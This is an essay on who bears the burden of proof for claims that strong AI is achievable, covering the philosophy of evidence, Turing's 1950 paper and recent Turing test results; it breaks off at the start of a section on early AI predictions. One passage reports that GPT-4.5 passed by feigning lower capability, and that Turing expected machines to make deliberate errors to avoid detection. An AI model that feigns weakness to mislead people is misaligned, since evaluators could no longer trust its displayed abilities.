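# The burden of proof for claims that strong AI is achievable

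## Strong AI, possibility and the burden of proof

The term "strong AI" has two meanings. John Searle, an American philosopher, introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program has a mind and understands things in the same sense as a person does. He contrasted this with weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Many engineers and journalists have since used "strong AI" to mean a machine with general human-level ability, regardless of its internal workings. This second meaning overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, although definitions of AGI vary enough that people disagree about whether particular systems qualify.

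Having a mind is different from having human-level ability. A machine might do all of a person's desk work without understanding anything, and a program might have the mind of a small child but be of little use to anyone. Test results are therefore direct evidence of ability, but inferring a mind from them requires a further argument. Searle aimed his best-known case, the Chinese Room, at the claim about minds. In it, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Searle granted for the sake of argument that the answers might be perfect.

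The dispute over whether people can build strong AI is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think and replied to a list of objections. Since then, believers have pointed to the human brain, thought experiments and, more recently, working systems, while sceptics have asked for results or tried to prove that the project must fail. Both sides have also argued about who has to prove what. The answer depends largely on which claim is at issue and on what "burden of proof" means.

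### Four claims that "achievable" can cover

Someone who says that strong AI is achievable may mean any of the following:

- Strong AI is possible in principle: nothing in logic or the laws of nature rules it out.
- Strong AI is feasible in practice: people could build it with means they have or can obtain.
- People will build it by a stated date.
- Somebody has already built it.

The list runs from the weakest claim to the strongest. A working machine would prove every claim above it on the list, since whatever exists is feasible and whatever is feasible is possible. The weaker claims are much less reliable as support for the stronger ones.

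Chess illustrates the gap between possibility in principle and feasibility. The rules allow only finitely many games, so a machine could in principle find perfect play by working through all of them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that the task involves about 10^120 lines of play. At a million lines a second, the work would take more than 10^100 years. The proof that the search is finite gives nobody a reason to expect to finish it. (Programs later beat the world champion by searching a tiny part of the tree, so the hopelessness of one method did not settle the prospects of the goal either.)

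Feasible machines can also go unbuilt. Charles Babbage, the English inventor, designed a mechanical calculator called Difference Engine No. 2 in the late 1840s. The Science Museum in London completed its calculating section in 1991, following his drawings and keeping to tolerances that Victorian workshops could have achieved. The machine worked, so it had been feasible for about 140 years. A prediction in 1850 that the engine would exist by 1860 because it was feasible would have been wrong, since the date also depended on whether anyone wanted it enough to pay for it.

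Nuclear fusion illustrates the difference between forecasting an achievement and showing that it has happened. Physicists know that fusion powers the Sun, and many have forecast fusion power stations. Those forecasts lent no support to Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons's 1989 claim to have produced fusion at room temperature in a laboratory cell. Other laboratories had to look for the heat and radiation, and they failed to confirm the result.

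In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) make a similar distinction in the debate over flying saucers. They observe that the size of the universe makes life on other planets quite plausible, yet most astronomers still think it exceedingly improbable that an alien spacecraft has reached Earth.

A little arithmetic makes the point general. The probability that people build strong AI by some date is a product of three terms:

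P(built by the date) = P(possible) × P(feasible, if possible) × P(built by the date, if feasible)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three terms are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a product of 0.135. If a philosopher then proves that strong AI is possible in principle, the first term rises to 1 and the product rises to 0.15. The proof may be important to philosophy, but it barely changes the forecast, because most of the doubt was in the other two terms.

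### Who owes evidence, and when

In ordinary use, having the burden of proof means owing arguments or evidence for a position, and having a heavier burden means owing better arguments or evidence than one's opponent. Textbooks on critical thinking often teach that one side of any dispute carries the burden, and that the opposing view wins by default if that side fails to meet it. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue instead, in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, that uneven burdens are much rarer than most writers suppose, and that people see them everywhere because they treat law courts and debating societies as models for all reasoning.

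Their case rests on what each practice is for. In formal debate, criminal law and safety, people care about something more than they care about the truth. A debate adjudicator may not penalise a team for an error of fact unless the other team points it out. That rule makes sense in a test of skill but would be absurd as a way of finding things out. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution to protect the rights of the accused, and they will throw out good evidence for the same reason. Dare and Kingsbury cite a New Zealand judge who dismissed a charge of cannabis possession because the police had searched the defendant unlawfully. A handyman who borrows a ladder to clean a gutter is right to want an assurance that it is safe, even if nobody has any evidence that it is rotten, because a fall would harm him far more than an uncleaned gutter would harm the owner.

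Dare and Kingsbury think that when the aim is truth, all sides normally have the same duty to give reasons. Their cautionary example is how doctors responded to evidence that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid was the cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterial cause in 1983, and that year an Australian conference rejected Marshall's report, one of only eight rejections among sixty-seven submissions. A double-blind trial in 1988 showed the bacterium's role, but the American National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. On Dare and Kingsbury's reading, gastroenterologists had treated the acid theory as the default and demanded too much evidence for the bacterial theory. They concede that some of the delay may have been reasonable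 caution about treatment rather than bad judgement about causes, since the existing drugs were safe and healed most ulcers, while the antibiotics had side effects.

Dare and Kingsbury argue that new and established theories must meet the same standard of proof. Supporters of a new theory have more work to do because supporters of the old one met that standard earlier and can point to the results. Similarly, a researcher who claims to have built a thinking machine has a lot of work to do, but a critic who claims that thinking machines are impossible cannot treat that as an established result unless someone has established it.

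Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, accept much of this and explain why uneven burdens still seem so common. They think "burden of proof" covers two requirements. An attitudinal burden is the requirement to have sufficient evidence for what one believes, and a dialectical burden is the requirement to produce evidence in a discussion. They compare the first to needing a visa to be in a country and the second to having to show it. A traveller needs the visa the whole time but has to show it only at certain points.

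An attitudinal burden remains even after a person meets it, and nobody can shift it to an opponent. If truth is the only aim, the burden is also equal for a claim and its denial, because evidence that raises the credence a person should give to the claim lowers the credence they should give to its denial by the same amount. The burden becomes unequal only if one kind of mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder.

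Dialectical burdens are often uneven because people have limited time and must choose what to investigate. Aijaz and colleagues describe three settings where this happens even though everybody wants the truth. Somebody who says that dinosaurs are extinct need not defend the claim, and a challenger should explain what is wrong with it. Somebody who reports cold fusion should give evidence first, because the claim conflicts with so much of what is accepted that discussing it without a reason would waste effort. A taxpayer should show the tax office the accounts, because the taxpayer has them. A company that claims to have built a machine with human-level ability is in the position of both the fusion chemist and the taxpayer, because its claim is controversial and it controls access to the system.

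According to Aijaz and colleagues, someone who makes an outlandish claim need not prove it to even out the burden of proof, and may only need to give a decent reason for taking it seriously. A demonstration can also be easy. They retell a story in which a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann after a concert that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann answered that he did play it from memory. The man thought for a while and told him that he was lying. With a piano in the room, Steuermann could have settled the matter in minutes by playing.

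Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish an evidential burden of proof, which depends on how plausible the competing claims are to begin with, from a prudential burden, which arises when a mistake in one direction would be worse than a mistake in the other. People accept many false alarms from smoke detectors and cancer screening because missing a fire or tumour is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. A prudential burden always has an evidential part as well. People who worry that mobile phones cause cancer, for instance, have to consider how likely such weak radiation is to do harm, and precautions that ignore the probabilities can paralyse policy.

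Decision theory gives the prudential burden a simple form. Let *a* be the loss from taking a precaution that turns out to be needless and *b* the loss from neglecting one that turns out to be necessary. If *p* is the probability of the danger, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means that the odds of the danger exceed *a*/*b*. If the loss from neglect would be ninety-nine times the loss from a needless precaution, a probability just above 1% is enough. A person can therefore sensibly prepare for strong AI while believing that it will probably not arrive, and the preparation is not evidence that it will.

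Pigliucci and Boudry also reject the popular rule that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes the positive claim. Anyone can restate a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "some machine can think" is logically equivalent to "it is false that no machine can think". The rule also doesn't match good practice. Historians who say that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps are making a positive claim, but the burden is on those who deny it, because historians have already provided the evidence.

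### Lycan's rule and how far it reaches

People who believe that machines can have minds often argue that this should count as possible until someone shows it to be impossible. The American philosopher William Lycan defends a similar rule in *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003), which discusses whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He holds that compatibility should be the default on this and every other topic. A theorist who calls something impossible when it is not obviously so "owes us an argument" (quoted by Aijaz and colleagues).

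The reasoning behind the rule appears in *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006), a blog post about a class that Lycan taught. Two statements are incompatible only if a deductive argument leads from one of them to the denial of the other. Until somebody produces that argument, the claim that they are incompatible has no support. Proving that something is impossible is also a larger task than proving that it is possible, because it requires excluding every case rather than finding one coherent case. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin has argued along these lines that people who think free will is incompatible with determinism have the greater dialectical burden.

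The rule is still debated, so nobody can cite it as settled method. *Whose argumentative burden, which incompatibilist arguments?*, a reply to Vihvelin, disputes how she divides the argumentative burden. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) shares Lycan's trust in common sense and, on that basis, finds it plausible that the burden falls on compatibilists.

Lycan's rule can also be read in two ways. If the burden is attitudinal, the rule permits a person to believe that something is possible without any evidence, which Aijaz and colleagues describe as very controversial. If the burden is dialectical, the rule only recommends that people treat it as possible in the present state of the debate and wait for someone to offer a new reason against it. Aijaz and colleagues find this reading more charitable.

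An unsolved problem in mathematics suggests that they are right. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Neither its truth nor its falsity is obviously impossible, so the attitudinal reading would let a person believe that both are possible. But mathematical statements are true in all possible circumstances or in none. If the conjecture is possibly true, it is true, and if it is possibly false, it is false, so the person's two beliefs would contradict each other. The rule does not lead to this contradiction when it is read only as advice about who should speak next.

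In that modest form, the rule has some force against sceptics about AI. Anyone who says that no computer could ever have a mind, or match a person in every ability, is asserting an impossibility and should say why. Many sceptics, including Searle, have accepted this. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric whom Pigliucci and Boudry cite through the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, compared someone with a presumption in their favour to troops who are safe inside a fort but exposed once they march out to fight. A sceptic who says only that strong AI has not been shown to be achievable keeps that protection, but loses it by claiming that strong AI is impossible.

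Lycan's rule, however, sets a default only for possibility, not for practical feasibility. An engineer may doubt that people can build a road bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland because of the materials, the depth of the ocean and the money required, without claiming that the bridge is a contradiction or would break a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* distinguishes logical and metaphysical necessity from a weaker kind that consists in someone's lack of ability or power, and practical feasibility is a question about ability and power. "You have not proved the bridge impossible" is a fair reply to someone who said that it was, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build it.

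### Bayes' rule and extraordinary claims

If no default settles feasibility, people have to weigh evidence, and Bayes' rule describes how. It is a theorem of probability that relates a person's confidence in a claim before some evidence to the confidence that is reasonable afterwards. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the odds after considering the evidence.

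Suppose that a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and that a piece of evidence is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are then 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 10,000 claims like this one, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, it turns up for 50 true claims and 495 false ones, and 50/545 is again about 9%. This is good evidence and raises the probability ninefold, but the claim is still probably false.

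The starting point makes a large difference:

| Prior odds | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 9% | 1,881 |
| 1 to 9 | 53% | 171 |
| 1 to 1 | 91% | 19 |

This helps make sense of the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Pigliucci's *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* traces its history. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan famous on television in 1980. He took it from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who asked for "extraordinary proof" in 1978, and Laplace and Hume had expressed similar thoughts. In terms of Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. Even a dull instrument reading is extraordinary evidence if it would almost never occur were the claim false. An astonishing performance is weak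 evidence if a trick or a lucky selection of examples would produce it just as often.

The same rule applies to missing evidence. In the head count above, the evidence is missing for 50% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, a ratio of 50/95, or a little over one half. Its absence lowers the claim's probability from 1% to about 0.5%. The drop would be much larger if true claims almost always produced the evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry illustrate this with fossils. Gaps in the fossil record barely weaken the theory of evolution, since fossils form so rarely that biologists expect gaps, whereas decades of alleged visits by alien spacecraft should have left better evidence than blurred photographs. A sceptic who cites the lack of results in AI therefore has to say which results we should expect by now, and why.

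Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof comes from people's different priors about whether strong AI is achievable. Suppose two people agree that a demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the claim. One started at odds of 1 to 99, is now at 9%, and asks for more evidence. The other started at even odds, is now at 91%, and sees no need for more. Each thinks the other has the burden, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning from the evidence. People who regard the human brain as a working example of a thinking machine will start high, while those who regard thought as beyond any computation will start near zero. The two sides won't settle who has to prove the claim until they discuss why their priors differ.

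Pigliucci and Boudry propose taking priors from the consensus of the relevant experts. Purely personal priors, they note, would make the burden of proof a matter of taste, since a believer in flying saucers could simply report a high one. Expert consensus works well for alien visitors, about whom astronomers largely agree. It helps less with strong AI, because computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about it, and it is unclear whose expertise should count. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that when the experts are silent, the burden rests on whoever makes the new or interesting claim, but in this debate both camps make such claims.

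No evidence can change the mind of someone who starts with a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Pigliucci and Boudry reserve this prior for logically incoherent claims. This explains the appeal of impossibility proofs in the debate about AI. Such a proof would justify a prior of zero and make it unnecessary to examine any machine, but only if the proof is sound.

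Truzzi thought that a true sceptic should neither believe nor disbelieve an unproved claim. Pigliucci thinks whether this is sensible depends on the claim's prior probability. Nobody should take sides on whether the number of stars visible over Rome on a summer night is odd or even, but it would be foolish to suspend judgement on whether quantum mechanics makes reliable predictions. Pigliucci agrees with Truzzi that a critic who goes beyond "not proved" and offers his own explanation has made a claim and needs evidence for it. For example, when a Mexican military crew filmed strange lights in 2004, several scientists confidently attributed them to meteor fragments, electrical flares or weather balloons. An investigator checked and found that they were flares from oil wells.

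### Thought experiments, and the step from conceivable to possible

Much of the evidence in this debate consists of thought experiments, in which people draw conclusions from imagined cases. It is hard to assign a likelihood ratio to an imagined case. Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, avoids this difficulty by treating thought experiments as arguments in "disguised, picturesque" form. He holds that pure thought can only transform what people already know about the world, so a thought experiment is exactly as good as its premises and inferences.

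One of Norton's examples is Einstein's spinning disk, measured with small rods. According to special relativity, a moving rod shrinks in the direction of its motion, so rods laid along the rim shrink while rods laid from the centre outwards do not. More rods therefore fit around the rim than Euclid's geometry allows, and the circumference comes out greater than π times the diameter. In 1919 Joseph Petzold put a rival case to Einstein. If the disk is treated as a set of nested rings, each of which shrinks along its own circumference, the circumference comes out smaller than π times the diameter. Both cases are vivid, but they cannot both be right. On Norton's account, at least one of the two arguments has a false premise or a faulty step, and the remedy is to write them out and look for it.

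Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, takes the opposite view. He believes that a few thought experiments give knowledge of nature that comes from a kind of seeing with the mind's eye, not from experience. His favourite is Galileo's on falling bodies. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If a musket ball is tied to a cannon ball, the pair is heavier than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should also hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. Aristotle's theory therefore contradicts itself, and Galileo concludes that all bodies fall at the same speed. Brown points out that Galileo used no new observations. He adds that the result is not a truth of logic either, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Galileo's argument would not rule this out, because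 tying two red bodies together does not make a redder one.

The colour example seems to help Norton at least as much. If bodies could have fallen according to their colour, then the step from "Aristotle is wrong" to "all bodies fall alike" needs the premise that nothing other than weight affects the speed, and that premise has to come from experience. It is false in ordinary air, where, as Brown himself reports, a cannon ball lands before a musket ball. But Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments*, objects that by Norton's empiricist standards the logical form of a thought experiment never justifies it in any deep sense. One can still use Norton's method without settling that question. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, adopt it for research on how people use computers, and assess a thought experiment by asking, among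 other things, whether its argument is valid and its premises true. A thought experiment about a thinking machine can be assessed in the same way.

Many such stories assume that whatever a person can conceive is possible. Cooper offers an account of why that might be so. A thought experimenter asks a "what if" question and adjusts the rest of her picture of the world to fit. On this account, the scenario is possible if and only if she can arrive at a consistent model. But it is unclear how she would know that the model is consistent. For example, anybody can picture the newspaper headline "Mathematician finds exception to Goldbach's conjecture" without seeing a contradiction, yet if the conjecture is true, such an exception is impossible.

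Stephen Yablo argued in 1993 that conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, though later discoveries can overturn that evidence. Conceiving, in his sense, requires imagining a situation in which the thing is true, and merely failing to notice a contradiction is not enough. In a 2002 paper, David Chalmers distinguished what seems conceivable at first from what would remain conceivable after ideal reflection, and defended a link between ideal conceivability and possibility. He added that facts people learn by experience complicate this link. Someone who seems to conceive of water that is not H2O has really conceived of a world in which some other liquid fills the lakes. That world is possible, but water itself could not have been anything except H2O.

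Peter van Inwagen is much more doubtful. In a 1998 paper he accepted that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood elsewhere in the room. He compared this with judging distances by eye, which works across a field but not for the Sun. For remote possibilities, he asked for far more detail than people usually supply. For example, hardly anybody has tried to imagine transparent iron in enough detail. That would require picturing iron's structure in the detail a physicist would need, not just a clear lump that somebody calls iron.

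By that standard, a novelist who describes a robot with feelings has shown very little, since the novel does not contain the program. The same is true of a philosopher who imagines a computer that says all the right things and understands none of them, since the philosopher has usually left out the program too. On Chalmers's view, both scenarios can count for more, but even a scenario that survives ideal reflection establishes only that what it describes is possible. For example, one can coherently imagine a machine that finishes Shannon's search of every game of chess, even though it would need more than 10^100 years.

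## Turing's replies to objections, 1950

When Turing (1950) asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* whether machines can think, he had no machine to offer as evidence. The computer he used at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and said that otherwise he would not have taken such pains over the mistakes in opposing views. The longest part of the paper answers nine objections. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, called the paper "propaganda" meant to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers could behave intelligently.

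### The imitation game

Turing thought that a dispute over the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would end in something like an opinion poll, so he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In most modern versions, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

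A machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game. Turing called this objection very strong, but said it need not be a concern if some machine could play well. Losing is therefore poor evidence that a machine cannot think, even though winning is supposed to be strong evidence that it can.

He also limited what he was defending. He asked only whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would. The claim that such computers are possible in principle is much weaker than the forecast for the year 2000 that he makes later in the paper.

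### What nine replies can establish

The nine objections appeal to the soul, the dreadful consequences of thinking machines, Gödel's theorem, consciousness, things that machines supposedly can never do, Lady Lovelace's remarks on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, the continuity of the nervous system, the lack of a set of rules covering all human conduct, and telepathy. Nearly all of them are reasons for thinking that no machine could think. Anyone who makes that claim needs an argument for it, and Turing tries to show that these arguments fail. For example, he replies to the objection from Gödel's theorem that its supporters have stated without proof that the human intellect is free of the limits that logic places on machines.

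Turing replies to the objection from consciousness by arguing that it holds machines to a standard of proof that people do not apply to each other. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answers that, on the strictest reading, the only way to know that a machine or another man thinks is to be that machine or that man. People set this doubt aside for each other through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, and doubts that Jefferson would dismiss good answers as a simple trick. A critic can reply that the cases differ because other people have brains like one's own and a computer does not, but this is a further argument that Jefferson had not given.

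If all nine replies succeed, they show only that nobody has identified a bar to thinking machines, not that no bar exists, let alone that anyone can build such a machine. Medieval alchemists similarly wrote replies to the philosopher Avicenna, who had argued in the eleventh century that they could not turn one metal into another. Even a perfect reply would not have helped them make gold, because chemical reactions do not change the nucleus of the atom, an obstacle that nobody knew about at the time.

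Refuting an objection removes only the doubt that the objection caused. Suppose someone would give thinking machines a 60% chance, but has lowered this to 10% because of Gödel's theorem. A good reply to the Gödel objection brings their estimate back to 60%, but it doesn't change the estimate of someone who never believed the objection.

What counts as a known obstacle to machine intelligence also depends on the science of the day. Turing believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming" and considered the objection based on it quite a strong one, since a human player who could read the interrogator's mind would beat a machine that guessed. He proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". The evidence for telepathy has not held up, so the obstacle he was trying to remove did not exist.

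### Things machines can never do

Some critics granted everything machines had done so far but insisted that there were other things no machine would ever do. Turing lists examples, including being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and using words properly. He remarks that people usually offer no support for these claims.

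Turing suspects that claims about what machines can never do rest on induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly and each useful for only one narrow job, and concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing compares this to the mistake of English children who generalize from the many people around them, decide that everybody speaks English, and think it silly to learn French.

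Turing also notes that most machines in the sample had very little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, even a thousand digits was rare. He thinks the complaint about narrow behaviour is really a complaint about small storage. If kindness or wit needs a great deal of storage, then a lifetime of looms, typewriters and adding machines will include no kind or witty ones, whether or not a larger machine could be either. The observation is almost equally probable on both views, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the induction is weak. The evidence would be stronger if people built machines with plenty of storage and those failed too.

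Turing also answers individual items on the list. He argues, for instance, that the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confuses breaking rules with reaching false conclusions. An abstract machine cannot depart from its own rules, but it can follow them perfectly and still print a false sentence. A machine that generalized from limited evidence would inevitably print some false sentences.

Turing noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do X rarely satisfied anyone, because people thought any mechanical method was "really rather base". Their objection had then become Jefferson's, which was about what machines feel rather than what they can do.

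### Lady Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Later writers turned this into the claim that a computer can do *only* what people tell it to do, but Turing points out that she did not write "only". He agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark leaves open whether some machine might think for itself. On this reading, she was reasonably reporting that she had no evidence of originality in the Engine. Turing says that she and Babbage had no obligation to "claim all that could be claimed".

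The stronger versions of the objection assert that there are things machines cannot do. One version is that machines never do anything really new. Turing replies that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow out of what he was taught. Another is that machines never take us by surprise. Turing replies that they often surprise him, usually because he has calculated in a hurry. He expects critics to say that the surprise is a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and answers that the same would be true of a surprise from a person or a book.

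Turing thinks the objection that machines can never surprise us rests on a false assumption, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he describes a short program at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. This shows that people can write rules whose results they cannot foresee. It is weaker evidence of originality, because a device that scrambles numbers is also hard to predict, and nobody would call it inventive.

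Turing's better reply concerns machines that learn. A person who programs a calculation wants a clear picture of every step, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is happening inside it. If such a machine found a good way to solve a problem, it would be odd to say the teacher had known how to order it to do so. In 1950 this reply depended on whether anyone could build a machine that learned well.

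### The positive considerations

Turing's strongest argument is mathematical. A discrete-state machine jumps between definite states. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of them. A small table gives the next position for every combination of present position and lever setting. Anyone with the table can predict what the wheel will do, and so can a digital computer. A digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can therefore imitate any discrete-state machine. Turing calls such computers universal.

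Because a digital computer can imitate any discrete-state machine, it could play the imitation game well if any such machine could. This does not show that any discrete-state machine would play well. The human brain is the obvious candidate, but Turing says that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine. He argues that the difference would not show in the game. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer that a differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, would give for the value of π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two apart. Conversation plausibly tolerates the same kind of approximation, but Turing does not prove that it does.

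The remaining considerations bear on practical feasibility. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of it, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9. He considered 10^7 practicable with the techniques of 1950, and noted that parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people who kept this up for fifty years might finish the job, provided that they threw nothing away. (Sixty people working every day would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits.)

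Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again, in a process like evolution but faster. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment really successful.

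Turing offered only rough estimates and a research plan, and he did not claim otherwise. He said the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He therefore accepted that a forecast needs a demonstration, but denied that his critics could dismiss the possibility in the meantime.

### The prediction and the test results

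Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure is part of this forecast, and that Turing's criterion for success is instead that the interrogator goes wrong as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman.

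The year 2000 passed without such a machine. The first good evidence of success in the three-party game came from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which tested large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one they believed was human. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. They gave some models a "persona" prompt, telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

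| System | Interrogator chose the machine as human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, both models met the criterion of indistinguishability, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real people. Without it, the models met only the looser standard in Turing's forecast, since interrogators were right less than 70% of the time but clearly more often than chance. That standard is not very demanding. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, missed it by only about three percentage points among the Prolific participants, who identified the human correctly in about 73% of games against it.

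Five minutes is a short test, and Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the language and culture would help judges do better than chance, but their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the experiment could have missed a real advantage.

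Interrogators have done better in other set-ups. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites ten trials in which interrogators picked out ChatGPT-4 nine times, and argues for longer tests with bonus payments. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people could still identify AI agents, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans' messages. Those models were not specially tuned for the task. Together, the results suggest that current systems can pass if someone prepares them well, but may not pass without that preparation.

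### What a pass is evidence of

Turing asked whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in the imitation game, and real ones now have. This proves that success is both possible and feasible in five-minute games with ordinary interrogators. His predicted date was about twenty-five years too early, and his storage estimate was probably too low. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at sixteen bits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, several thousand times his figure, though a smaller program might also succeed. He was more accurate about method. Language models learn from examples and reward signals, and their makers understand little of what happens inside them, much as he expected of the child machine. However, the models need far more text than any child hears.

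Passing the imitation game shows that a machine thinks only if one accepts the game as a substitute for the original question, "Can machines think?" Turing considered that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but conceded that opinions would differ about the substitution. Some who reject it have argued that a machine could pass by looking up stored replies. Others go further than Turing did. According to the blog post *Turing cycles*, a commentary in *Nature* uses his paper to argue that current AI has general intelligence.

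A more practical criticism is that the test measures how human a machine seems. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* says that the model passed by pretending to be less capable than it is. That was within the rules, since Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection. But Jones and Bergen's figures support the criticism. A measure of intelligence should not double when the same model is given a persona, as GPT-4.5's score did, from 36% to 73%. Nor should it give almost the same score to ELIZA and GPT-4o, which is vastly more capable.

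Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. In response to the charge that machines pass by using simple tricks, they argue that a machine has to seem more human than half of its human rivals, which superficial style alone could not achieve. This argument is fair for conversation and covers some of the things on Turing's list. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that well-prompted models can show the same humour and fallibility as people. The argument is weaker for reasoning, which the interrogators seldom tested. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, whereas Turing's sample questions included a sum and a chess problem. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more, with expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts.

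## The demand for results by Dreyfus and Lighthill, 1965–1974

Turing had said that only the experiment would settle the matter. By the late 1950s researchers were carrying it out, and some claimed success prematurely. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, said in 1957 that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

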